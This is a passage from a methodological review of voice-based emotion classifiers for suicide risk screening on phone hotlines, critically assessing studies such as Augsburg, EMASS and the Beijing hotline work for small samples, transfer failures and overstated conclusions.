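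Telephone audio sampled 8,000 times per second can't hold frequencies above 4,000 Hz, and traditional phone networks also remove most sound below about 300 Hz. The lower range includes the fundamental frequency of most adult voices, so software has to infer pitch from the spacing of the overtones. Converting the audio to a higher sampling rate doesn't restore the lost frequencies. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), a paper about locating words in speech, compares simulated phone audio with 58 real call-centre recordings on loudness, noise, the highest and lowest frequencies present and the slope of the spectrum. Before other tests, a validator could make the same comparison between a tool's training data and a hotline's calls.

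Compression may affect some emotions more than others. In listening tests for *OpenACE* (2024), speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second lost quality, and the loss differed significantly between emotions. The listeners rated sound quality, so they may still have recognised the emotions. Compression can also help classifiers. In tests of *AffectCodec* (2026), a compression method designed to preserve emotion, a classifier did better on compressed audio from one English dataset than on the original. The developers suggest that compression removed irrelevant differences between recordings.

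**Language** can affect how a model interprets pitch. Mandarin uses pitch contours to distinguish words, so a model trained on English may mistake part of a word for an emotional rise or fall. Customs for expressing emotion also differ. *AffectCodec* attributes its weaker result on a Chinese dataset to subtle, regulated expression of emotion, though the dataset may be difficult for other reasons. Earlier work cited in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) found that a change of language affected human listeners less than it affected an older type of classifier. Jordan and colleagues found mostly English and Mandarin datasets in the clinical studies they reviewed.

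Illness and its treatment change speech directly. Depression often slows it, and *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2026) found more pauses among the depressed participants in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. An emotion model trained on healthy actors may label such speech sad or neutral whatever the person feels at that moment. Sedatives can also slow speech, and some antipsychotic drugs stiffen the muscles that produce it. If doctors give these drugs more often to the patients they consider most at risk, a classifier can learn to detect the treatment rather than the risk.

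### From acted to natural speech

Zhang and colleagues trained two speech language models, which take in audio and answer in text, on 35 emotion datasets in 15 languages. The better one, Qwen2-Audio, averaged a macro F1 of 66.0 out of 100 on the acted datasets and 40.1 on the natural ones. They trained and tested it on each dataset separately, so the 26-point gap does not include any loss from training on acted speech and testing on natural speech.

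Part of the gap comes from how researchers build acted datasets, in which actors usually read the same few sentences in every emotion. At least three of the 28 acted datasets have only one or two speakers, and Zhang and colleagues split such small datasets at random, which puts the same voices in training and test sets. More data alone doesn't seem to close the gap, since the model scored below 40 on MSP-Podcast, by far the largest dataset, with about 213,000 clips.

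*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 93 teams worked on MSP-Podcast. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the eight-emotion classification task with a macro F1 of 0.43. Guessing among eight equally common emotions would score about 0.125. The system combined 14 models, most of which used an automatic transcript as well as the sound. On the team's own held-out clips, the best single model with text scored 0.440, and the better of the two sound-only models scored 0.403.

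Even this score was measured without the hardest clips, because the test set excluded those on which listeners could not agree (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025).

### Scores within and across datasets

The table compares results on familiar and less familiar data. Its Qwen2-Audio rows show results for the model as released and after training on the dataset.

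| Test | Measure | Familiar data | Less familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression interviews, same speakers or new ones (Yeh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 97.7% | 58.7% |
| MEDUSA, the team's own test clips or the organisers' | Macro F1 | 0.472 | 0.432 |
| Adolescent suicide risk, voice recorder or phone app | Macro F1 | 0.807 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2-Audio, acted English (CREMA-D) | Macro F1 | 91.1 | 66.2 |
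| Qwen2-Audio, acted German (EmoDB) | Macro F1 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, Mandarin talk shows (EmotionTalk) | Macro F1 | 60.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts (BIIC-Podcast) | Macro F1 | 41.0 | 20.0 |

The true gaps for Qwen2-Audio may be larger. Its developers haven't disclosed all its training data, which may include some of the test clips, and the right-hand column uses the best of five prompts for each dataset. MEDUSA's score fell by 0.04 even though the language and type of recording stayed the same. Some of that drop was predictable, because the team had used its own test clips to choose between models.

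The choice of pretrained speech model can affect results as much as the data does. In one cross-dataset test in *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025), scores ranged from 21 to 72 out of 100 depending on which model supplied the features.

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, come closest to isolating the effect of language. They trained one model on 104 hours of English podcasts and another on 102 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin, from two collections labelled by the same procedure. Both models rated arousal, valence and dominance in Mandarin speech. On the development clips, the English model scored roughly 0.05 to 0.10 lower than the Mandarin model in nearly every comparison.

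One of their measures was the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which penalises a model for being consistently too high or too low as well as for ranking clips wrongly:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the predictions and the labels, the σs are their standard deviations, and the μs are their averages. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and both standard deviations are 1. If the averages match, the CCC is 0.6. If the model rates every clip one point too high, the CCC falls to 0.4, although the ranking of the clips stays the same.

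A risk tool can fail when recording conditions change. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve and its cut-off flags 10% of callers at one hotline. If the phone line at a second hotline raises every score by half a standard deviation, the tool flags about 22% of callers there. Its AUC doesn't change, so external validation should report the share of callers flagged as well as the AUC.

*Investigating Generalizability of Speech-based Suicidal Ideation Detection Using Mobile Phones* (Pillai and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant test for suicidal ideation itself. It used spoken phone diaries from 786 people in four groups: people with major depression, people who hear voices, people with persecutory thoughts, and students. Models trained on one group often did poorly on another.

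### Twenty patients in Augsburg

Gerczuk, Amiriparian and colleagues, in *Exploring Gender-Specific Speech Patterns in Automatic Suicide Risk Assessment* (2024), recorded ten women and ten men on emergency admission to a psychiatric department in Augsburg, Germany. Fifteen of the 20 were in a severe depressive episode. A doctor rated each person's near-term suicide risk from 1 to 6. Four men and three women scored 5 or 6, which counted as high risk.

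The patients read three short stories aloud, twice each, which gave 1,160 phrases. The researchers ran the phrases through several feature extractors, including a wav2vec 2.0 model already tuned to recognise emotion in MSP-Podcast. A simple classifier classified each phrase, and a majority vote across a patient's phrases decided that patient's result. The researchers tested on one patient at a time and trained on the rest.

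A single classifier for all speakers, using the emotion-tuned features, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 45% to 49%, no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy rose to 74% with separate classifiers for men and women, and to 81% when the researchers also scaled each phrase against other readings of the same sentence.

A possible reason, based on the emotion model's scores, is that high-risk men sounded more aroused than low-risk men, while high-risk women sounded less aroused than low-risk women. A single classifier would have had to learn both patterns. Gerczuk and colleagues cite an earlier study of psychiatric inpatients in which agitation was associated with past suicide attempts in men only. That study supports a difference between the sexes but doesn't show that the pattern reverses in women.

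With seven high-risk and 13 low-risk patients, only two results round to a balanced accuracy of 81%. The classifier was right about either six high-risk and ten low-risk patients, or all seven high-risk and eight low-risk patients. In the first case, the Wilson interval is about 49% to 97% for sensitivity and 50% to 92% for specificity. The published interval of 70% to 85% is much narrower because the researchers resampled phrases instead of patients. Classifying one more or one fewer high-risk patient correctly changes the balanced accuracy by seven points.

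The 81% was also the best of 24 results, from four sets of features in six configurations. A classifier that tossed a coin for each patient would reach 81% about once in 200 tries, so the chance of at least one such result in 24 independent tries would be about 11%. The real configurations shared features and patients, so the 11% is only a rough guide.

When the researchers tested the classifier for women on a high-risk woman, its training data included only two other high-risk women. Adding the other sex's recordings at a tenth of their normal weight reduced accuracy from 74–81% to 49–52%. This drop might reflect a true reversal between the sexes, or the classifier might have depended too heavily on a few people. The very small p values for the arousal difference don't show which explanation is right, because they were calculated as if phrases from the same person were independent.

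Amiriparian, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Suicide Risk Assessment*, analysed the same 20 patients without splitting them by sex. Their best score from speech alone was 66.2%, from sustained vowels, and the emotion-tuned features never scored meaningfully above chance. Adding information about the patients improved the best score, but the gains were erratic. With the picture-description recordings, adding a history of self-injury without suicidal intent raised the score from 60.3% to 94.4%, the highest they reached.

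The results from these twenty patients justify testing the two sexes separately in a larger study, but the sample is too small to establish how accurate the tool is or that the reversal exists outside this group. Estimating a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 high-risk people. Doing this for each sex would take about 350 patients in total if the proportion at high risk were the same as at Augsburg.

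Moving the tool to a hotline would also be difficult because phone recordings contain nothing above 4,000 Hz. Two of the five acoustic features that the researchers singled out compare energy in lower and higher frequency bands, and the higher band reaches 5,000 Hz.

### Retraining a method and transferring a model

Researchers testing on a second dataset can either retrain the same method on new labelled data, which produces a new classifier, or apply the original classifier unchanged. Papers don't always make clear which approach was used. A good result from retraining shows that the method can work on both datasets, but a service without its own labelled calls needs a classifier that works without retraining.

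In an invented example, high-risk callers sound agitated at one hotline and flat at another. A classifier trained at the first hotline links high arousal to risk, while one trained at the second links low arousal to risk. Each has an AUC of 0.75 at its own hotline, but the first classifier's AUC at the second hotline is 0.25, which is worse than guessing. If two papers each reported only the 0.75, the second would appear to replicate the first, even though the classifiers use arousal in opposite ways.

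Lyberatos and colleagues did some of each. They took an emotion model tuned on IEMOCAP and applied it, without further training, to five datasets, one of them made up of psychiatric intake recordings from about 200 people. Its outputs, which covered neutral, happy, angry and sad speech, joined other measures of the voice and the transcript, 82 in all. The researchers then trained a new classifier on each dataset:

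| Dataset | What the classifier detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, Italian | Depression | 0.88 |
| EATD, Chinese | Depression | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, English | Depression | 0.63 |
| Intake recordings | Attention difficulties (ADHD) | 0.67 |
| Intake recordings | Depression | 0.63 |
| Intake recordings | Anxiety | 0.59 |

The results were weakest overall for the intake recordings, where the researchers kept each speaker on one side of the train-test split. After correction for multiple tests, only the negativity of patients' words still distinguished depressed from non-depressed patients. None of the voice emotion scores did. In the Italian recordings, sadness remained significant.

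The emotion model scored stressed speech as happier and less sad than unstressed speech on StressID, a laboratory dataset of people doing stressful and neutral tasks. Stress raises arousal, and a model with no category for fear or worry has to assign an energetic voice to one of its other categories. The same error on a crisis line could lead the model to score an agitated caller as happy.

Lyberatos and colleagues call shimmer, the irregularity in loudness between vocal fold vibrations, the most prominent feature for both stress and anxiety. But their stressed speakers had lower shimmer than the unstressed ones, while in the intake recordings higher shimmer went with more anxiety. Stress and anxiety are different, and the anxiety result was no longer significant after correction. Still, a classifier that learned the stress pattern would tend to get the anxiety pattern backwards. *A Smartphone-Based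 Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* cites reviews that similarly warn that the direction and size of voice effects can vary with the task, the language and the recording conditions.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on some labelled data from the new source, falls between the two. *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection* describes moving a model from voice-recorder audio to a phone app as external validation in real-world settings. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on app recordings, so the test shows how well it adapts. Accuracy fell only from 0.808 to 0.779, but macro F1 fell from 0.807 to 0.719, which suggests that the model did noticeably worse on one of the two groups. The paper gives no score for the model before fine-tuning, which is the version another service would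 receive.

In *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech* (2015), Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues trained models on German recordings from a 2014 competition on depression and tested them directly on patients recorded when they were admitted to hospital for suicide risk and again when they were released.

### Remedies and their measured gains

**Speaker normalisation** rescales each person's features against their own average. This removes fixed differences such as a naturally high voice, but if someone sounds flat for a whole call, it removes the flatness too. Using an earlier, calmer call as the baseline would avoid this, but most anonymous hotlines don't have one. In Augsburg, scaling by sentence raised the best result from 74% to 81% but lowered the score of a smaller feature set from 63% to 46%. This scaling works only when everyone reads the same sentences.

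Adversarial training adds a second network that is trained to identify the speaker or dataset from the model's internal features, and penalises the model when that network succeeds. Yeh and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on unseen speakers by only about three percentage points. Gideon and colleagues also used adversarial features on phone calls. The method can make risk detection worse if the datasets differ in risk. For example, if most high-risk speech comes from one hotline, removing the differences between hotlines also removes some of the information that distinguishes high-risk speech.

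To handle background noise, researchers can train one network to both clean up the speech and recognise the emotion. One study reports that this raised macro F1 by 3.7% when speech and noise were equally loud.

Multilingual pretraining trains a model on many languages before it is trained on emotion labels. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that their model had trouble with Mandarin valence because its pretraining was mostly in English, though they say this would be hard to verify. On the Augsburg data, Amiriparian and colleagues compared a multilingual model with a version tuned further to German. The German version did worse in most comparisons, though 20 patients are too few to settle whether tuning to the local language helps.

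**Adaptation on local data** has the clearest evidence. Halmai and Gosztolya fine-tuned their English model on small amounts of Mandarin and compared it with the model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin. These are CCC scores on the test clips:

| Dimension | Trained on 102 hours of Mandarin | English model after adaptation | Mandarin used to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 | 10 hours |
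| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 | 20 hours |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 | 10 hours |

Ten to 20 hours of local speech was as effective as about 100 hours. Twenty hours still meant 9,747 clips, each labelled by three to five annotators, or roughly 29,000 to 49,000 judgements. The Beijing hotline already has more than 9,747 labelled segments, but most services have none.

The table also shows that valence, how negative someone sounds, was hard to predict even with 102 hours of Mandarin speech. Arousal was much easier to predict, but in Augsburg higher arousal went with higher suicide risk in one sex and lower risk in the other. Even after successfully adapting an emotion model, a hotline might therefore not know what a high arousal score means for a particular caller.

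Pillai and colleagues also tried adaptation on their phone diaries and found that standard methods were often ineffective. Choosing the training examples most similar to the new group worked better.

Local data used to adapt a model can't also be used to test it. A hotline with 300 rated callers might adapt the model on 150 and test it on the other 150. The result applies to that hotline, and another hotline has to adapt and test the model on its own callers.

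### Reporting results by subgroup

An overall score can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose a test includes 100 high-risk callers, 80 women and 20 men. The tool flags 68 of the women and eight of the men, so its overall sensitivity is 76%. Among men it is only 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 61%. This would be a serious failure, because men die by suicide more often than women in most countries.

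Validators should publish the counts of flagged and unflagged cases for each subgroup, so that readers can calculate confidence intervals. These subgroups should cover at least sex and age, and also phone line, accent or first language where the hotline records them. Small subgroups will have wide intervals. Su and colleagues considered their subgroups too small to analyse, but publishing the counts anyway would let later researchers pool them with their own.

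## Checking whether predicted emotions track suicide risk

Testing a classifier on new speakers, at other hotlines and in other languages shows only whether it can reproduce emotion labels. To be useful, a two-stage tool must also predict emotions that differ between people at risk and people who are just as upset but not at risk. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. They test it by checking whether the score relates to other measurements as theory predicts.

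### The case for a link

The integrated motivational-volitional model, an influential theory, proposes that negative emotion makes people more sensitive to defeat and entrapment, which then lead to suicidal thoughts. Researchers test such ideas with ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people to rate how they feel at that moment.

Scott and Brown (2025), in *Revisiting the Affect Regulation Model of Suicide Ideation*, prompted 140 young adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour seven times a day for three weeks. Participants with higher average negative affect, such as sadness, anxiety, anger and shame, tended to report stronger suicidal ideation. The correlation was 0.59, so negative affect accounted for about 35% of the differences in ideation between people. Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and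 Negative Affect*, found a similar share, 39%, among 99 psychiatric outpatients in Madrid followed for six months.

Changes within one person were much less informative. When a participant in Scott and Brown's study felt one standard deviation worse than usual, suicidal ideation about two hours later was only 0.14 standard deviations higher. When each participant was analyzed separately, the effect was statistically significant in 31% of them. *Emotion Reactivity Moderates the Association Between Momentary Negative Affect and Suicidal Thinking* (Wittler, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) found in two samples that negative affect predicted later suicidal intent more strongly in people whose emotions are easily aroused. A tool could therefore use a fairly strong relationship when comparing callers with one another, but only a weak one when following one person from hour to hour.

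A single call may also be too small a sample of a caller's emotions. In *Tracking Emotion Intensity and Lability after Hospital Discharge*, Tezanos (2022) collected daily emotion ratings from 45 adolescents for a month after they left psychiatric hospital. Intense negative emotion in those ratings predicted more severe suicidal ideation one and four months after discharge, when adjusted for ideation and depression at the start. Emotion ratings collected only once, at the start, did not predict the severity of ideation at either point.

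Emotion dysregulation, or difficulty understanding, accepting and controlling emotions, is also related to suicidal ideation. *The mediating effect of emotion dysregulation* found a correlation of 0.50 with ideation in the past week among patients with depression. *An investigation of whether emotion regulation mediates the relationship between attachment insecurity* found a correlation of 0.33. *The Role of Emotion Dysregulation in Understanding Suicide Risk* reviewed fourteen clinical studies, most of which found a positive relationship, with one exception among patients with eating disorders.

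These correlations probably overstate what a voice tool could use. Participants rated both their own emotions and their own suicidal thoughts, so part of the correlation reflects how readily someone admits to feeling bad. The measures also overlap, since the Madrid team counted hopelessness and psychological pain as negative affect. Everyone in the Pittsburgh and Madrid samples had recently been suicidal, so neither study shows how suicidal people differ from other distressed people.

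### The case against

Callers who aren't suicidal can be very distressed. *Comparisons of Characteristics Between Psychological Support Hotline Callers With and Without COVID-19* covers 1,154 callers to a Chinese hotline, 541 of whom phoned about pandemic-related problems. Those 541 rated their distress at 74 out of 100 on average, although 52% of them reported no suicidal ideation. Even if every caller with ideation had given the maximum rating, the others would have averaged 51, so their real average was almost certainly higher.

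Hopelessness and suicidal ideation don't always rise together. *Analysis of characteristics among unemployed callers to the psychological support hotline* reports that, among unemployed callers to the Beijing hotline, those with a psychiatric diagnosis had less suicidal ideation than the rest but more hopelessness and depression. Even a tool that detected hopelessness perfectly would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order for ideation. *Adolescent emotional dysregulation and suicide* describes emotion dysregulation as a feature of many diagnoses, so it isn't specific to suicide risk.

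Few callers to general helplines phone mainly about suicide. *Loneliness and emotional support helpline use in Spain* covers 20 years of contacts, and suicidality was the main reason for only a small proportion of them.

Detecting only negative emotion may also miss part of suicide risk. Studies cited in *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* suggest that hopelessness comes more from a lack of positive emotion than from an excess of negative emotion. A classifier that labels speech only as negative or non-negative can't detect that lack, because it puts cheerful speech and empty, neutral speech in the same category.

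Some suicidal people sound flat or calm. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, an enlarged version of the veterans study, compares 84 recordings made by veterans while they had suicidal ideation with 504 made without it. The veterans' voices were less animated and varied less in energy when they had suicidal ideation, though each measure explained only 4% to 6% of the variation. Overall loudness and the length of pauses did not differ significantly. The only caller the Australian classifier missed also spoke calmly.

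### Expressed and felt emotion

Giordano, Giacomelli and Graziosi (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied an Italian collection of acted speech in which every clip has both an intended emotion and the judgements of five listeners. Their models mostly confused the same pairs of emotions that listeners did. That is a good sign for predicting how someone comes across, but it does not make the models better at identifying what the speaker feels.

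El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between perceived and felt emotion. They trained models on podcast clips that outside listeners had rated for valence and activation (arousal), then tested the models on MuSE, a set of 273 English monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings right afterwards. The table gives CCC scores.

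| Comparison on MuSE | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings and speakers' own ratings | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Audio model and observers' ratings | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Audio model and speakers' own ratings | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Observers and speakers did not agree at all about activation, so a model that matched the observers perfectly would also have failed to predict what the speakers reported. Agreement was much higher for the actors in IEMOCAP (0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence), but they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly judging how they came across.

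El-Tawil and colleagues also found that when speakers talked about things that mattered to them personally, a language model using the transcripts predicted felt valence with a CCC of 0.8, compared with about zero for the least personal monologues. This is more encouraging for hotlines, where callers mostly talk about things that matter to them. But the same model had also rated how personal each monologue was, and its predictions came from the words, which a counsellor already hears.

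The sound of the voice alone seems to reveal much less about sadness than the words do. For *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults, who rated their emotions at the same time. For people the models had not seen, the best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.24 with self-rated sadness. Models using only text features reached 0.23, and those using features from wav2vec 2.0, which also capture some of the words, reached 0.20. Models using only traditional acoustic measures predicted nearly the same sadness for everyone. Sadness was rare in this sample, so it might be easier to predict on a crisis line.

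These figures give a rougher but more realistic estimate than the earlier chain of correlations. If predictions from speech correlate 0.24 with felt sadness, felt negative emotion correlates 0.59 with ideation, and speech relates to ideation only through emotion, then the tool's output would correlate about 0.14 (0.24 × 0.59) with ideation and explain about 2% of its variation. Averaging many recordings of the same person should raise the correlation, but most hotlines have only one call from each caller.

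The direction of the acoustic effects is also uncertain. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* (Li, Maddala and colleagues, 2026) found that 289 students spoke more quietly, at a lower pitch and with less variation in pitch when they felt worse. Some of its authors work for the company behind the app. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* found that among patients with depression, more variation in pitch went with more severe depression, and all the effects on mood were small (0.08 to 0.18 in standardised units). A classifier trained on the students' pattern would tend to misclassify the patients.

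### Phone calls after leaving hospital: the EMASS study

Gideon and colleagues tested both stages, from voice to emotion and from emotion to suicidal ideation, on natural phone calls. Their dataset, the Ecological Measurement of Affect, Speech, and Suicide (EMASS), covers 43 people for eight weeks each. The patients joined during a psychiatric admission, and an app recorded their side of every call after discharge.

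| Group | People | Calls | Hours | Minutes per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 19 | 1,780 | 239 | 8.1 |
| Psychiatric controls (admitted for other reasons) | 7 | 761 | 51 | 4.0 |
| Suicidal ideation | 12 | 1,208 | 93 | 4.6 |
| Suicide attempt | 4 | 295 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Published total | 43 | 4,078 | 402 | 5.9 |

The groups add up to 42 people and 4,044 calls, so one person with 34 calls is missing from the breakdown.

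Participants rated eleven emotions in surveys sent three times a day, and the researchers labelled each call with the ratings from the next survey. They had too little data to train an emotion model from scratch, so they started with one trained on three other datasets. It estimated whether activation and valence were low, medium or high in each segment of a call. A second network then used summary statistics of those estimates over the whole call to predict whether the person had rated a given emotion high or low.

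The researchers tested the second network on people it had not been trained on, using only calls made within an hour before a survey. Of these 216 calls from 16 people, 201 came from 13 healthy controls and 15 came from three people with suicidal ideation. None came from psychiatric controls or from people who had attempted suicide, so the study provides almost no evidence that the network recognised emotion in the people it was meant to help.

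With pretraining on other emotional speech, the mean AUC over the eleven emotions was 0.63. Standard acoustic features reached 0.53 and rhythm features 0.54, both close to chance, so the pretraining helped. Anger at others was the easiest emotion to predict (0.78, from eight people), while sadness reached only 0.54. Hopelessness, probably the emotion most relevant to suicide risk, reached 0.72, but that figure comes from 21 calls by two people.

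The 0.63 is the AUC for telling one person's calls apart by emotion, averaged over people who were nearly all healthy. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* miscites it as the AUC for classifying 43 people by whether they had recent suicidal ideation.

In the second stage, the researchers tested whether the predicted emotions could separate people with suicidal ideation from healthy controls, using 2,988 calls from 12 people with ideation and 19 controls. They dropped excitement, sadness and shame, which the network had predicted with an AUC below 0.6. For each of the other eight emotions, they calculated the standard deviation of the predictions across each person's calls. People with ideation had less variation, and the difference was significant for guilt, hopelessness, irritability, anger at others and anger at oneself. The average of those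 five standard deviations separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79.

The healthy person had the more variable predictions in about 180 of the 228 possible pairs of one healthy control and one person with ideation, a proportion of about 0.79. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.62 to 0.96. If the researchers had chosen the measure in advance, a result this far from 0.5 would arise by chance less than once in 100 tries.

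But the researchers chose the five emotions because those emotions separated people with suicidal ideation from people without it in this same group of 31. They also used the data to decide that less variation indicated ideation. The earlier research they cite had found either more emotional instability in people with suicidal behaviour or no link. If they had predicted more variation in people with ideation, as the first of those findings suggests, the same data would have given an AUC of 0.21. The five emotions also aren't independent evidence, because the networks that predicted them all used the same features.

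The comparison group is a more serious problem. The people with ideation had just left a psychiatric hospital and the controls were healthy, so depression, medication or a quieter social life could account for the difference. Call lengths suggest this, since healthy controls' calls averaged about eight minutes, whereas those of both psychiatric controls and people with ideation averaged between four and five. A classifier could therefore separate healthy people from recent inpatients by call length without detecting anything about suicide. The seven psychiatric controls would have been the right comparison, but the researchers excluded them because they had too little data. Even if they had been included, comparing them with the twelve people with ideation would have required an AUC of about 0.78 to reach significance.

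The lower variation might also come from the network. When a model's predictions for unfamiliar voices are uncertain, they tend to fall near the middle of its range, which would look like emotional flatness. The test calls came almost entirely from healthy people, and if the training calls did too, the patients' voices would have been unfamiliar to the network. Participants' own surveys could help settle this by showing whether people with ideation reported less variable emotions, but Gideon and colleagues don't report that comparison. They call their findings preliminary and suggest that speech may differ from self-report or that they had too few participants.

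### Comparing 46 callers to the Beijing hotline

Wang and colleagues combined wav2vec 2.0 features with pitch and MFCCs, using an attention mechanism that learns which parts of each feature set to weight most heavily. They trained the model on 84 callers, tested it on 21 others, and report an F1 of 79.13% for negative emotion.

That score almost certainly describes non-negative speech. The test set had 1,880 negative and 2,171 non-negative segments, and the published accuracy was 75.19% with a recall of 87.75%. If the recall were for negative segments, the F1 would be 76.7%. If it is for non-negative segments, the F1 comes out at exactly 79.13%, and the published scores of five other versions of the model fit in the same way. The reconstructed results are:

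| Experts' label | Model: negative | Model: non-negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1,141 | 739 | 1,880 |
| Non-negative | 266 | 1,905 | 2,171 |

On this reading, the model missed 39% of the negative segments, and its F1 for negative emotion was about 69%. Its average F1 over both classes was about 74%, lower than the 77% for wav2vec 2.0 alone. The apparent gain from combining features would then disappear, and the model would count about a quarter fewer negative segments than the experts did.

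The team also tested the method on ViSEC, a dataset of 5,280 YouTube clips labeled with four emotions, because its language, Vietnamese, is tonal like Mandarin. Accuracy was 73.30%, against 72.72% for an earlier method that also used pitch and about 62% for wav2vec 2.0 alone. The lead over the earlier method is three of the 528 test clips. Because the researchers retrained the model on Vietnamese speech, the result shows that using pitch can help in a second tonal language, but not that the Beijing model works elsewhere. The dataset comes from films, podcasts and game shows and has no information about suicide risk.

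**The emotional change rate.** To compare callers, the researchers counted the negative segments in each call and calculated an emotional change rate (ECR), the average size of the step from one segment's score to the next:

ECR = (|e₂ − e₁| + |e₃ − e₂| + … + |eₙ − eₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

Here e is the model's probability for the emotion in a segment, and n is the number of segments. The table shows how the formula behaves for four invented callers with five segments each. The last column gives the standard deviation, the kind of measure Gideon and colleagues used across calls.

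| Caller | Probability of negative emotion | ECR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Calm throughout | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Increasingly distressed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Same scores in another order | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The change rate is the same for a caller in constant distress as for one who stays calm, so it can't identify someone who is steadily despairing. It also rises with the classifier's errors. If a caller's emotion never changes but the classifier's scores vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 0.15, as could happen on a poor phone line, the expected change rate is about 0.17.

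The researchers held follow-up interviews with the 46 callers over 12 months and found suicidal behaviour in 22 of them. They analysed roughly the first 30 minutes of each call separately because counsellors assess suicide risk during that time.

| Measure | Part of the call | Suicidal behaviour (22) | None (24) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative segments | First 30 minutes | 24 | 21 | 0.77 |
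| Negative segments | Whole call | 37 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Emotional change rate | First 30 minutes | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Emotional change rate | Whole call | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

None of the differences is significant. The largest gap in negative segments, 37 against 30, may partly reflect longer calls, because callers who talk longer produce more segments of every kind. Within the fixed 30 minutes, the gap shrinks to three segments. The percentage of each caller's segments that are negative would have been a fairer measure than the count.

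With groups of 22 and 24, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73. Wang and colleagues observed much smaller differences, about 0.25 standard deviations for negative segments and 0.4 for the change rate, judging by the published confidence intervals. If the true differences are that size, the study had roughly a 13% chance of detecting the first and a 25% chance of detecting the second. Detecting them reliably would take about 250 callers per group for negative segments and about 100 per group for the change rate.

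The study therefore can't rule out a real difference. For the whole call, the 95% interval for the difference in change rate runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes both no difference and a large one. Even if the observed differences were real, they would give AUCs of only about 0.57 and 0.61.

The researchers' conclusions go well beyond these results. In the results section, they acknowledge that the two measures "do not effectively differentiate" the groups in this dataset. Yet the abstract proposes that emotional fluctuation could be a new feature for assessment scales and risk prediction, and the introduction describes the patterns as possible biomarkers with substantial clinical relevance. The final summary mentions the higher change rate but omits that it was not significant. The researchers support their idea with graphs of six callers, but they do not explain how they chose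 them and contradict themselves about which three belong to the suicidal group.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

People with suicidal ideation had less variable emotion than the comparison group in EMASS, but callers with later suicidal behaviour had more variable emotion in the Beijing data. The simplest explanation is chance, since the Beijing difference is small enough to be noise and the data are compatible with a true difference in the other direction.

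If both differences are real, they may not conflict, because Gideon and colleagues measured variation between calls over eight weeks, while Wang and colleagues measured changes between segments a few seconds apart. A person could feel equally bad in every call for two months and still swing between crying and composure within each one.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Healthy people's moods go up and down with ordinary events, so recently discharged patients' moods might look flat by comparison. In Beijing, everyone in the comparison group had phoned a support hotline, so both groups were probably distressed. The outcomes differed too, with one study measuring recent ideation and the other measuring suicidal behaviour in the following year.

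Studies of self-reported emotion don't consistently link suicidal ideation to either larger or smaller changes in emotion. In the Madrid study, how much a patient's negative affect varied was unrelated to their average level of ideation, but it explained 15% of the differences between patients in how much ideation varied. *The association between variability, intensity, and persistence of suicidal ideation* found that variable ideation predicted later suicidal behaviour in patients with bipolar disorder, and that affective instability did not change that relationship. A pilot study, *Using Biosensor Devices and Ecological Momentary Assessment to Measure Emotion Regulation Processes*, found stronger ideation after smaller changes in negative affect, which fits the EMASS result better, but that analysis included only 12 people.

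Classifier error could explain either result. Uncertain predictions near the middle of the range would lower the standard deviation in EMASS, and noisy predictions would raise the change rate in the Beijing data. Until someone measures variation the same way in both kinds of data, neither high nor low emotional variability is a sound basis for flagging a caller.

### Checks for a validator

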